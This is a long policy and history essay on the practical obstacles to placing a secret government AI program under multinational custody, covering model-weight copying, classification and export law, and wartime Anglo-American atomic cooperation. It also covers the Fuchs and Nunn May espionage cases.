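# Operational barriers to transferring a classified AI program to international control

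## What a transfer to international control would have to move

Over the past century, governments have occasionally had to share secret technical programs with other states. Britain sent atomic scientists into the American bomb project during the Second World War. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over atomic energy, but the negotiations failed. When the Soviet Union broke up, four of its republics had nuclear weapons on their soil and had to agree on who would command them. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands have enriched uranium together since the 1970s through Urenco, a company whose centrifuge designs are secret.

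Artificial intelligence could raise the same problem. A government might run a secret program to train frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability yet reached, and then agree to place it under an organization that several states govern ("the international body"). No program of this kind is publicly known, so any conclusions about one drawn from the older cases are inferences.

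"International control" covers arrangements of very different depth. Under inspection, a state keeps its plants and lets foreign inspectors check them, as states do with civil nuclear material under the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under joint governance, several states fund a common institution and vote on its work, as at CERN, the European physics laboratory. A full transfer goes further by moving custody, which means physical possession of a thing and the power to decide who may use it. A hotline between capitals or a treaty on testing would not move custody.

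The officials who carried out a transfer would have five things to deal with.

- Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Whoever holds a copy and enough chips can run the model, and the old owner has no simple way to prove that it kept no copy.
- The international body would have to bring in foreign nationals, people who are not citizens of the state that runs the program, and that state would have to trust them with its secrets before it had much ground to.
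- Secret findings, such as training methods or flaws in a model's defenses, need review before outsiders read them, and nobody can take a finding back after its release.
- The chips and data centers stand on one state's territory and draw on its power grid, so that state could seize them or switch them off.
- The existing staff know how everything works, and they would have to shift their loyalty from one government to a body on which its rivals might sit.

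### Secrets and exports

Classified information is information that a government restricts by law to people who have a security clearance and need the information for their work. A clearance is the government's decision, after vetting, that a person is eligible to see such information. The second condition, called need-to-know, applies to each document, so even a general with the highest clearance may not browse a program outside his duties. Managers of the most secret projects also use compartmentalization, which gives each worker only the part of the program that the job requires. This probably means that few people inside a classified AI program could describe the whole of it to a new owner, and that some of them would need new permissions before they could prepare the inventory.

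In the United States, most classified information is secret because an official decided to classify it. The exception is nuclear-weapon information, which the law calls Restricted Data and treats as secret from the moment it exists.

States also share secrets with one another, usually on the condition that the recipient not pass them to a third state without the owner's consent. Britain keeps this control over a British intelligence report even when the copy is in an American safe. A government therefore could not, on its own, transfer a program that had absorbed material from allies to an international body, because each ally could veto the transfer of its own contribution. An ally's pages can be removed from paper files, but removing its material from model weights is harder. A model trained on an ally's reports may have absorbed some of their content, and engineers have no dependable way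 to remove what it learned from a given report.

Export control is a separate body of law from classification. It covers goods, software and technology that a private company may own and that may not be secret. An American engineer without a clearance can work on an export-controlled chip design, but the company may need a government export license to send the design abroad. It may also need a license to share the design with a foreign national inside the United States, because American law treats that as an export to the person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Permanent residents are exempt from this rule.

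Declassifying a file would let uncleared citizens see it but would not authorize anyone to send it to an office in Geneva. A government that wanted the transfer could issue the export licenses or change the rules. But deemed-export law depends on each employee's home state, so if an international body had staff of forty nationalities, the question would arise for each nationality. The government can also restrict commercial models, as it did in June 2026 when it barred foreign access to two Anthropic models.

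### Why weights are unlike plutonium

Most thinking about international control of a dangerous technology began with nuclear material, and much of it depends on inspectors being able to count and weigh plutonium. A kilogram that moves from one vault to another is no longer in the first. Inspectors compare what entered a plant with what left it, and although large plants always show some discrepancy, the records put an upper bound on how much can be missing.

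A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the file), stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A copy is identical to the original, takes little effort to make and leaves no mark on the file it came from. Inspectors who watch the former owner delete its weights therefore learn nothing about whether other copies exist. Handing over the weights gives them to a new holder without taking them from the old one. Several states could jointly lock an encrypted model with threshold secret sharing, which divides the key into shares so that a set number of holders must combine theirs to recover it. This would not protect an unencrypted copy that someone made beforehand.

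Two things weaken the contrast. Running a large model takes many specialized chips, which inspectors can count, unlike files. Weights also lose their value faster than plutonium does, because better models replace them. A hidden copy of last year's model would worry the international body's members less each month if the body kept training better models than anyone else, but the copy might be the best model in the world if the body's training stalled.

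### Who builds frontier models in late 2026

Governments buy AI from companies, even for secret work. Vincent (2026) reported in September, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the Pentagon runs commercial frontier models in its classified systems. The department was then replacing Anthropic's models after a contract dispute. Anthropic had wanted to bar certain uses in mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons, and the department insisted on all lawful uses. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that about 90 percent of the work had moved and that relying on a single model had been a mistake. A government that relies on commercial models could not simply hand its AI to an international body, because its suppliers own the weights.

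The closest publicly known thing to classified training is a Pentagon plan. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, officials were discussing secure data centers where companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. The department would still own the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with a clearance. The resulting model would be privately owned but contain state secrets. It would be harder to transfer than a model owned entirely by the state, because both the company and the state would have a claim on it.

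The US government is borrowing models from industry for the Energy Department's Genesis Mission. The mission is an obvious place to look for a national training program because it involves the laboratories that design nuclear weapons and commentators have compared it to the Manhattan Project. *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2025) describes a platform that links supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets for energy, science and national security. In August 2026 the department added an open models initiative, which is hard to reconcile with a secret flagship model. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion and that companies have pledged $2.5 billion in computing, model access and similar support.

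A Senate draft for fiscal 2027 would cap the Energy Department's work on the Genesis Mission at roughly $468 million. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) cites a projection that the leading training run of 2026 alone will cost $1.1 billion. On these figures, the department could not pay for a frontier model with its Genesis funding.

This evidence cannot rule out a secret program. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people without the public knowing about it, and secret budgets do not appear in Senate summaries. The evidence is also American, so it cannot show what China or any other state is doing. It does fit a simpler explanation, that governments use company models because the companies have the best ones.

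### The American position

The present US government does not want international control. President Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported. He also acknowledged that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. At the same meeting, President Xi Jinping of China called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

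The United States and China have agreed to something much narrower. In September they set up a regular dialogue and promised a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House fact sheet did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said at the time that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a way for either side to warn the other promptly, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). A day later, EconoTimes reported that the channel was still under development (*U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). Neither government would give up custody of anything under these arrangements.

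Washington has been more open with friendly states, but it still emphasizes protection. On November 15 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on guarding sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. A transfer would require the United States to reverse this policy. That is possible, since the US government proposed an international atomic authority in 1946 after running the Manhattan Project in secret until 1945.

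### Proposals for national and multinational projects

The best-known call for a national project came in 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive work. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The idea has since gained support on the left. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues for taking the technology away from oligarchs.

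*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no side on whether the United States should centralize development, but it gives the main objection, that a project without enough caution and security could damage national security more than leaving the work to companies. A race under state direction may also leave its leaders with no way to stop if the systems prove unsafe. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore give such a project a board with binding authority, formal checkpoints before each new stage, and a unit to develop ways of verifying international limits on AI. That unit would be useful to anyone who later had to arrange a transfer. State ownership might not prevent the concentration of power, either. Gibbons points out that the American president alone can order a nuclear launch, even though the government owns the weapons.

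Multinational proposals differ mainly in who would own the project. Abecassis and colleagues want "bridge powers", capable economies outside the United States and China, to pool their chips, researchers and data, with CERN and Airbus as precedents. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in such countries. Their partnership would build new models instead of taking over an existing secret program, so it would avoid most of the tasks that a transfer involves but would have to build what it would otherwise inherit.

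The main objection to it is the gap in computing power. By the blueprint's own figures for October 2025, the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the other G7 members together had 79,000, roughly one fourteenth as much. Abecassis and colleagues reply that firms such as DeepSeek and Mistral came close to the frontier on smaller budgets, but concede that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) would avoid the gap by keeping the United States in charge day to day and giving other states a say in only a few decisions.

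Another design, open global investment, leaves development with companies. They would sell shares to people and governments around the world, and the host state would regulate them and promise not to expropriate them. Existing property law could support much of this without a new treaty organization. However, the host could still block sales or break its promise, and foreign shareholders would have votes and dividends but no custody of the weights. Advocates of this model object that projects run jointly by states tend to be slow, and they doubt that such a project could keep its secrets with a research staff from nearly 200 countries.

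## British and French scientists in the Manhattan Project, 1943–1946

British scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime American program that built the first atomic bombs, under a written agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill. A smaller group of French scientists worked for the British in Canada, in a peripheral part of the project. The United States kept custody of the plants and the bombs throughout, so this was not a transfer to international control. But American officials had to decide which foreign nationals to trust and what to show them, and an international body taking over a classified AI program would have to make the same decisions about people from many more countries.

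### The cut in information

Britain was ahead in atomic bomb research at first. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a fairly small amount of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. A British committee finished two reports on the idea in July 1941, and an American review committee received copies, according to Fakley's *The British Mission* (1983), which draws on Margaret Gowing's official history. Roosevelt then proposed a joint project. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, the British were unenthusiastic because they thought their science was ahead. Churchill's science adviser, Lord Cherwell, had also warned him against depending on another country's enrichment plant, even a friend's.

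By the summer of 1942 the American project had overtaken the British one. Britain had neither the steel nor the skilled workers for even a pilot enrichment plant. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project (code-named Tube Alloys), warned that its early research was "a dwindling asset" and in August offered the Americans closer cooperation. By then the US Army was taking over the American project, which General Leslie Groves would soon lead, and the Americans probably thought Britain had little left to contribute. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in June to share information without restriction, but they had not put the agreement in writing. The officials who ran the project could therefore be unaware of it, or pretend to be (International Churchill Society, 2013).

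James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior official in the American effort, wanted to stop most sharing with the British. Nuclear Secrecy's *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (2012) reproduces his December 1942 letter to Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime science office. In it, Conant gave his reasons for essentially abandoning the British and asked for a clear ruling before the Army's full-scale work began. He thought the line between research and development was too blurred for the two countries to exchange research freely while restricting development. Separating them would probably be harder still in an AI program, where the people who run experiments and the people who train the final model share much of the same code.

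That month Roosevelt approved limiting Britain to information it could use during the war. Conant put the limit into practice with a memorandum in January 1943, and the Americans stopped sharing information on bomb design and the properties of plutonium, among other subjects. Fakley writes that the only real exchange left concerned gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium by forcing it as a gas through fine barriers, and the use of heavy water to slow neutrons in a reactor. In February Churchill complained to Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest aide, that the War Department was asking Britain for reports on its experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs" (Churchill, 1943, *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)*).

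Brown blames Groves, whom he calls Anglophobic, for persuading Roosevelt and his advisers to restrict the exchange. Conant's letter suggests that the civilian scientists needed little persuading. They also correctly suspected that Britain wanted the information for its own postwar purposes. At a meeting in Washington in May 1943, Cherwell told Bush that Britain wanted to be able to build its own weapon soon after the war.

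The British looked into going ahead alone and concluded that they could not finish in time to affect the war in Europe. Bush and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, cleared up several misunderstandings with Churchill in London in July, and the British drafted an agreement.

### The Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on August 19, 1943. It came into force the same day, but the British government published it only in 1954, as the treaty record in UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943) indicates. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) gives the text, which has five articles:

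1. Neither country would ever use the bomb against the other.
2. Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
3. Neither would give third parties any information about the project without the other's consent.
4. Because the United States was bearing most of the burden of production, the American president would set the terms on which Britain could share in any postwar industrial or commercial advantages.
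5. The two governments would set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington and exchange information under rules that varied with the subject.

The Quebec Agreement's consent rule gave Britain a say over the use of weapons it had paid little toward. By Fakley's figures, Britain was spending about half a million pounds in 1943, when the Americans already expected to spend more than a billion dollars. Britain consented to the bomb's use against Japan at a meeting of the Combined Policy Committee in July 1945. But American forces held every bomb, so Britain had to rely on the Americans to keep their promise. A state that could veto some uses of an AI model, but did not have custody of the weights or the data centers, would depend in much the same way on whoever did.

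To gain British admission to the project, Churchill accepted the commercial article of the Quebec Agreement, in which he expressly gave up any commercial interest beyond what the president considered fair. This addressed the American suspicion that Britain wanted a postwar atomic industry.

The Combined Policy Committee had six members: Stimson, Bush and Conant for the United States, Field Marshal Sir John Dill and Colonel J. J. Llewellin for Britain, and the minister C. D. Howe for Canada. Canada did not sign the agreement, but Howe was included at Churchill's suggestion, according to a letter in the Churchill Archives Centre (1943). The committee was to agree on and review the program of work in the two countries, allocate scarce materials and equipment, and settle questions of interpretation. It worked under the control of the governments and had no voting rule, so a serious dispute would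 have gone back to the two leaders. Groves, who was not a member, ran the project day to day. This is a discouraging comparison for an international body, since even two close wartime allies did not give their joint committee power over the program's managers.

The international agreement restricted information on a need-to-know basis. Committee members and their immediate technical advisers could exchange everything, but scientists could exchange information fully only with people working on the same part of the research. Exchanges about the design, construction and operation of large plants required special arrangements approved by the committee, based on whether they would help finish the bomb sooner. What a British scientist could learn therefore depended on where the Americans placed him, and the British had no access to subjects on which none of their scientists worked.

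The two leaders made several omissions that later caused trouble. They set no end date and no procedure for leaving, and they did not say how either country would vet the people it sent. They also did not tell Congress, although a future Congress could change the law on which the exchange depended.

### Vetting by an ally's assurance

British and American agencies arranged the vetting between themselves, and the Americans accepted British clearances without making their own inquiries. According to an FBI summary of its investigation of the physicist Klaus Fuchs, the Manhattan Engineer District, the Army organization that ran the project, never asked the bureau to investigate him or any other member of the British mission. Groves had relied on the British Supply Mission's assurance that British security had cleared everyone before they traveled. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study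 by the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, found that the district had received written assurances about individual scientists but had not asked what evidence supported them, because Britain was a sovereign nation.

Both documents date from after the arrest of Fuchs, so their compilers had reason to put the blame elsewhere. Fuchs and Alan Nunn May were the two Soviet spies among the scientists London had vouched for. The FBI could point out that under an April 1943 arrangement it stayed away from the project's staff unless military intelligence asked for help. But the practice is not in doubt, because in February 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the Army, told the FBI that it still accepted British and Canadian investigations, just as those countries accepted American ones.

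This deference had practical reasons. The project had to hire tens of thousands of people quickly, and its security officers had to look for German, Italian and Japanese agents as well as Soviet ones. Some of the scientists were refugees whose past nobody could check. Fuchs and the Italian physicist Bruno Pontecorvo had spent most of their lives in Germany and Italy, which were then enemy countries. Pontecorvo was not a British citizen when he visited the project's laboratory in Chicago in 1944. American staff were not always fully vetted either. Nuclear Secrecy quotes a letter, apparently by Groves, admitting that some people with needed skills had started work before the Army finished investigating them, and that damaging information about some of them emerged later.

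Vetting by assurance would be much harder to defend for an international AI body. American officials knew and broadly trusted Britain's security service. If forty member states vouched for their own nationals, the host would have to rely on the assurances of services even when it and they spied on each other. The host could insist on vetting everyone itself, but that would give it a veto over the body's staff, which the other members might reject. In March 1950 the FBI suggested a compromise in which the foreign service would hand over a report supporting each clearance and the person would fill in a questionnaire that American investigators could see. A body could adopt that as a minimum, though paperwork would not have made it easier to trace a refugee's life in wartime Germany.

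### Where the British worked

James Chadwick, who led the British scientists in America, saw the scale of the American effort and decided that Britain should give up the idea of a wartime project in England and send its people to help. He got on well with Groves, and Fakley attributes the quick resumption of cooperation almost entirely to such working relationships.

About 35 British scientists joined Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley, which was separating uranium isotopes with magnets, and most stayed until the end of the war. Another team worked on gaseous diffusion in New York, but all its members had left by the autumn of 1944. Nineteen members of the British mission went to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. They had no separate laboratory there and joined existing American groups. Six headed joint groups. Frisch led the team that first demonstrated the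 critical mass of uranium-235, the amount needed to sustain a chain reaction, and James Tuck suggested the explosive lenses that made it possible to compress a bomb's core evenly.

Plutonium was the main subject closed to the British. At Los Alamos they could not join the groups that prepared the metal or studied its chemistry and metallurgy, and none of them worked at Hanford, the site in Washington State where the reactors produced it. Work was compartmentalized by nationality as well as by job, so even a British chemist with the right skills could not have worked on plutonium.

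The barriers were weaker inside the sites that the British did enter. According to the Joint Committee's study, Fuchs was one of three British scientists with complete access to the diffusion work at Columbia University in New York, and no information at Los Alamos was withheld from him. This is compatible with Fakley's account of the closed plutonium groups, because scientists at Los Alamos discussed one another's problems in regular meetings, where a man who could not join a group could still hear its results.

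Short visits also let information past the barriers. Nunn May, who worked in Montreal, visited the Chicago laboratory three times and came to understand several of the problems that engineers had overcome in building the Hanford reactors.

The same study estimates that about 200,000 people worked on the American, British and Canadian projects and that only a few hundred could have given the Soviet Union sweeping information. Compartmentalization partly explains this, but most employees also lacked the education to understand the main secrets. Britain had picked the allied scientists for their expertise, so a large share of the 54 or so at Berkeley and Los Alamos probably belonged to those few hundred. An international body would have the same problem if it recruited foreign researchers for senior technical posts, because they could not do the work without seeing the secrets the host most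 wanted to protect.

Groves used to say that the British had made a substantial contribution but that the United States could have managed without them. According to the Joint Committee's study, American scientists were almost unanimous that the bomb would have come significantly later without their British and Canadian colleagues. Neither judgment was based on a measurement. Groves had a reason to play down the foreign contribution because he had opposed wide sharing from the start, while the congressional staff had a reason to emphasize it because they were explaining why the project had taken security risks.

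### The Montreal laboratory and the French

The French scientists joined the project through Britain. Before the war, Frédéric Joliot-Curie led a group in Paris that was among the first to study the fission chain reaction. He and three colleagues, Hans Halban, Lew Kowarski and Francis Perrin, put their names on patents for using it, Halban's son told the Nuclear Museum. According to Nuclear Secrecy, they also applied for a patent on a bomb, but the French authorities did not grant it until 1951. When Germany invaded in 1940, Halban and Kowarski fled to England with most of the world's supply of heavy water, while Joliot-Curie stayed in Paris.

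Halban reached Montreal in November 1942 to set up a laboratory, which took over two floors of a new building at the Université de Montréal (University Affairs, *Rediscovering a secret science lab*). The British ran it with Canadian support, and its staff hoped to build a heavy-water reactor. The Americans cut off the exchange of information almost at once. Theatrum Belli's *Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys (1939-1945)*, a thesis summary, reports that the French lost touch with Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago, which achieved the first controlled chain reaction that December. Halban lost his last chance to build the first heavy-water reactor when Fermi decided to build one himself. The Quebec Agreement restored only part of the exchange, and in 1944 the British physicist John Cockcroft replaced Halban as head of the laboratory.

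The French scientists were in an awkward legal and moral position because they worked under British secrecy rules on a project that depended on American information, but also had obligations to France. According to Groves's memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *France acquired a bargaining power out of all proportion*, their task in coming to Britain was to get the best terms they could for France's future interests in atomic energy. British officials had made patent arrangements with Halban and Kowarski well before the Quebec Agreement. Bush distrusted the whole connection, partly because he did not want foreigners to control atomic energy and partly because nobody could be sure of Joliot's loyalties while he was living under German occupation.

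Other French scientists joined the Free French government in Algiers. The group in Montreal stayed in contact with them and, through them, with Joliot. In July 1944 French members of the laboratory told Charles de Gaulle about the bomb when he visited Ottawa.

That November, three months after the liberation of Paris, Halban traveled to London and then went to see Joliot. Anderson let him go because Britain wanted to settle the patent question and felt bound by its earlier promises. Groves considered the visit a breach of the article on third parties. His agents questioned Halban closely when he returned to London, and Groves concluded that Halban had disclosed important information about American research. Halban maintained that he had given away no secrets. At the end of December, Groves and Stimson took the matter to Roosevelt. Halban lost his place in the project and had to stay in North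 America for about a year.

Groves complained that France could now threaten to bring in the Soviet Union if its allies shut it out, and that the United States could do little about it. He was angry and defending his own security system, and de Gaulle had known of the bomb for months before Halban saw Joliot. But Britain had promised the Americans not to share information with third parties after taking on obligations to citizens of a third country, and it could not fully honor both commitments.

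A classified AI program could contain similar conflicts even if everyone had acted in good faith. Its researchers might have signed agreements with former employers, or its government might have promised an ally access to certain results. Nuclear Secrecy's account of the patents suggests that Bush knew of the French claims early, but the Americans still had no settlement with France when Paris was liberated. Before a transfer, officials would therefore need to list earlier promises as well as secrets, and settle any promises that conflict.

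### What the allies took home

Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) records that in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full atomic collaboration after Japan's defeat unless both sides ended it. According to Brown, Roosevelt told nobody in his government about the agreement, and it had no effect after his death. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers promised continued scientific exchange, but Truman soon abandoned that commitment. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then ended most of the exchange.

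Congressional leaders learned only in 1947 that the United States needed British consent to use the bomb, and an arrangement in January 1948 removed that requirement. An AI transfer that relied on a secret deal between leaders could fail in the same way, so the host state's legislature would probably have to approve it first.

The British scientists still had the knowledge they had gained after the exchange was cut off. A small group of British ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb. William Penney, who had worked on explosives at Los Alamos, led the design, and Britain tested a plutonium device in October 1952. The device used implosion, which most of the British at Los Alamos had worked on. Plutonium was harder because the Americans had kept them away from it. *Canada's Plutonium Contribution to Britain's Nuclear Weapons Programme* (Gowing, 1974) describes how some of the missing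 experience came from Canada. Britain recruited scientists from the Montreal laboratory and used work done in Canada on separating plutonium in its own program.

The first British test came seven years after the first American one. Britain's exclusion from the American program may explain some of that gap, but Britain was also nearly bankrupt and did not commit itself to a weapon until 1947. Fakley, an official of the British defense ministry, writes that the wartime collaboration had greatly helped the British program, and that when the two countries resumed cooperation in 1958 they found their weapons technology had developed in remarkably similar ways. If so, the break delayed Britain and led both countries to duplicate some work, but did not keep the main principles secret for long.

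Excluding people from an AI program would probably protect its weights better than its methods. A researcher who leaves can remember which training approaches worked and which failed, but cannot memorize a terabyte of parameters. The remembered methods would be of little use without enough chips, just as Britain could not use what its scientists knew about implosion until it had plutonium.

French scientists also used their Canadian experience at home. Kowarski's work led to the first reactor in Canada, which started up in September 1945, and he later supervised the first French reactors, according to the Nuclear Museum. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a chemist who had worked on plutonium in Chicago and Montreal, led the team that extracted France's first plutonium in 1949. France did not test a bomb until 1960, but the delay is weak evidence of how well the American exclusion worked, because the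 French had seen much less of the weapon design than the British and French governments put off the decision to build a bomb until the 1950s.

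## Fuchs and Nunn May: spies among the allied scientists

The cases of Alan Nunn May and Klaus Fuchs, the two Soviet spies among the scientists Britain had vouched for, are the strongest historical evidence that admitting foreigners endangers a secret program. However, at least three Americans also spied at Los Alamos, so foreign participation cannot fully explain the espionage.

### Nunn May in Montreal

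Nunn May was British by birth and had become a communist before the war. He joined the British project at Cambridge in the spring of 1942 and moved to Montreal in January 1943, where he became a senior member of the laboratory's nuclear physics division. Shortly before the war ended, he met a Soviet officer in Montreal and gave him tiny samples of two kinds of uranium. He also wrote a general report on what he knew about atomic energy. According to the Nuclear Museum, he passed on information about reactors, the first bomb test and the amounts of nuclear material at the main American plants.

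Nunn May seems to have given away more than he admitted at the time. In a statement that The Independent quoted after his death, he said he had borrowed documents, many of them American, from the laboratory's library and lent them to a Soviet agent, who had them copied in Ottawa and brought them back. He kept doing this after the bombing of Hiroshima.

According to his stepson, Paul Broda, in Spyscape's *Atomic Spies, Part 2*, Nunn May feared that radioactive material could be scattered as a weapon to make large areas uninhabitable, so he decided on his own initiative to tell the Soviet Union what he knew.

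In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with papers that identified Nunn May. The authorities let him go home to London, hoping he would lead them to his Soviet contacts. Investigators followed him for several months before arresting him in March 1946. He pleaded guilty on May 1, received a ten-year sentence and left prison at the end of 1952. According to the catalogue of The National Archives in London, he never explained how he became a spy or identified anyone else involved.

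Historians disagree about how much harm Nunn May did. History of Rights' *Alan Nunn May* argues that there was never any real danger that the Canadian spy ring would reveal atomic bomb research to the Soviets. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy took him more seriously because he had learned about the Hanford reactors during his visits to Chicago. The skeptics are probably right that he could not have revealed the bomb's design, since he was not working on weapon design. But his account of the library documents suggests that he passed on a good deal about reactors.

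### Fuchs and his couriers

Fuchs joined the German Communist Party as a young man and fled to Britain in 1933, when the Nazis came to power. He was working at Edinburgh University when the war began. The British government interned him as an enemy alien, first on the Isle of Man and then in Canada. In 1941 he returned to Britain and joined Tube Alloys, the British atomic project, under Rudolf Peierls. He became a British citizen the next year.

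Fuchs was already spying by then. According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, he contacted an exiled German communist in late 1941 and offered the Soviet Union information on the project. A Soviet intelligence document quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* dates his recruitment to August 1941. From 1942 he met a Soviet agent, Ursula Beurton, in Banbury and gave her secret documents.

Fuchs went to New York with the British mission in 1943 and moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. His American contact was Harry Gold, whom he knew only as "Raymond". They met in New York, Boston and Santa Fe. Fuchs gave Gold written information, much of it quantitative, on uranium enrichment and the design of the bomb. After he returned to Britain in 1946, he became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic laboratory, and continued to spy. In 1948 he passed on American ideas about a hydrogen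 bomb that did not lead to a workable design.

American codebreakers eventually exposed Fuchs. In a project called Venona, they deciphered some of the wartime messages that Soviet agents had sent to Moscow, including reports of Gold's meetings with Fuchs, code-named REST. Investigators narrowed the suspects to Fuchs and Peierls. The Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA 1950) recorded that the FBI and British intelligence identified Fuchs as REST in August 1949.

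Neither government wanted to reveal Venona in court, so MI5 needed other evidence. It read Fuchs's mail and listened to his telephone calls but found nothing. William Skardon, a former police officer, arranged several talks with Fuchs, using as a pretext the university post that Fuchs's father had taken in East Germany. In December 1949, Skardon told Fuchs that MI5 knew he was a spy. Fuchs denied it, but confessed a month later. Police arrested him in February 1950, and on March 1 a court sentenced him to fourteen years in prison, the maximum. The conviction rested entirely on his confession, according to The National Archives' catalogue.

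An international AI body might face the same problem. One member's intelligence service could learn from a secret source that a researcher was a spy but be unable to show the evidence to a court or to the other members. The body would then need a rule for removing staff on evidence its directors could not see, and members might abuse the rule to get rid of each other's nationals.

### What MI5 knew about Fuchs

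MI5 had reason to suspect Fuchs before he saw any secrets, and it reviewed him several times.

1. **Before the war.** The German consul in Bristol reported that Fuchs was a communist. British officials discounted the allegation because it came from a Nazi government about one of its opponents.
2. **1941.** Officials at first wanted Peierls to tell Fuchs as little as possible. Peierls replied that Fuchs would be useless to him without knowing exactly what the work was for, and that there was "no half-way house". The officials gave in. According to Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, by an independent researcher, the formal checks went on for months after he had begun work. During that time Peierls took him to Cambridge to meet Hans Halban, a member of the project's technical committee.
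3. **1943–1944.** One assessment in his file concluded that he was unlikely to cause trouble but might well pass information to "undesirable quarters". MI5 cleared him for America anyway. One of its officers, Major Garrett, thought he would be "rather safer in America" because he would find it hard to meet communists there.
4. **1946.** Michael Serpell, another MI5 officer, argued that Fuchs's quiet political behavior did not make him any less dangerous. MI5 investigated him again, including the old allegations, and found nothing incriminating.
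5. **1947.** A British official in Washington asked the US Atomic Energy Commission to clear Fuchs, and the commission did so on November 7. The FBI later found no record that the commission had asked it to check his name.

The Americans, who relied on Britain's assurances, seem to have known nothing of MI5's doubts.

MI5 looked for communism mainly in public political activity, which Fuchs avoided, as a competent spy would. Its evidence was also weak, and Britain was seriously short of physicists. Its officers could not have known that Fuchs was already in touch with Soviet intelligence, and most refugees with left-wing pasts were not spies. But the officers who saw the risk had no way to warn the people at Los Alamos, in another country, who would bear it. If Britain had been required to hand over a report supporting each clearance, as the FBI proposed in 1950, General Groves might at least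 have kept Fuchs away from weapon design.

### How much time the Soviet Union saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Most estimates of how much sooner this happened because of espionage are between one and two years:

| Source | Whose spying | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, 1950 | Fuchs | One to two years |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1951 | Fuchs, Nunn May, Greenglass and Pontecorvo | At least 18 months |
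| David Holloway, 1995 | All espionage | "Months or even years" |
| Timothy Gibbs, Cambridge thesis | The atomic spies | At least a year |

Dean gave his estimate in a magazine interview, which the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950) summarized. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reasoned that the United States had built three uranium enrichment plants because it did not know which method would work best, while the Soviet Union could avoid many of the American mistakes. But the committee counted Bruno Pontecorvo among the spies, although nobody had proved that he was one. Dean and the committee also had no access to Soviet records.

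Gibbs's *British and American counter-intelligence and the atom spies, 1941-1950* attributes the gain to Soviet scientists' ability to copy American technology. Holloway, a Stanford historian who interviewed Soviet weapon scientists, is more cautious. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) summarized his book as finding that the stolen secrets cut "months or even years" from the Soviet program. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), he said the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without the intelligence, though more slowly, and gave no figure for the delay.

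Holloway is cautious for several reasons. The Soviet Union had strong physicists, two of whom had calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need only about ten kilograms of uranium-235. The intelligence was also useless until the government acted on it. A British report on the bomb reached Moscow in October 1941, but the Soviet government did nothing, partly because German troops were approaching the city and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a crash program only after Hiroshima.

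A shortage of materials then held the program back. In August 1945 Soviet officials did not know where they would get enough uranium. Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific director, reportedly said that a hundred tons of uranium oxide found in Germany had saved a year in building the first reactor. If so, that one stockpile saved about as much time as all the spies did, by the lower estimates. Kurchatov had promised a bomb in 1947 and missed that date by two years.

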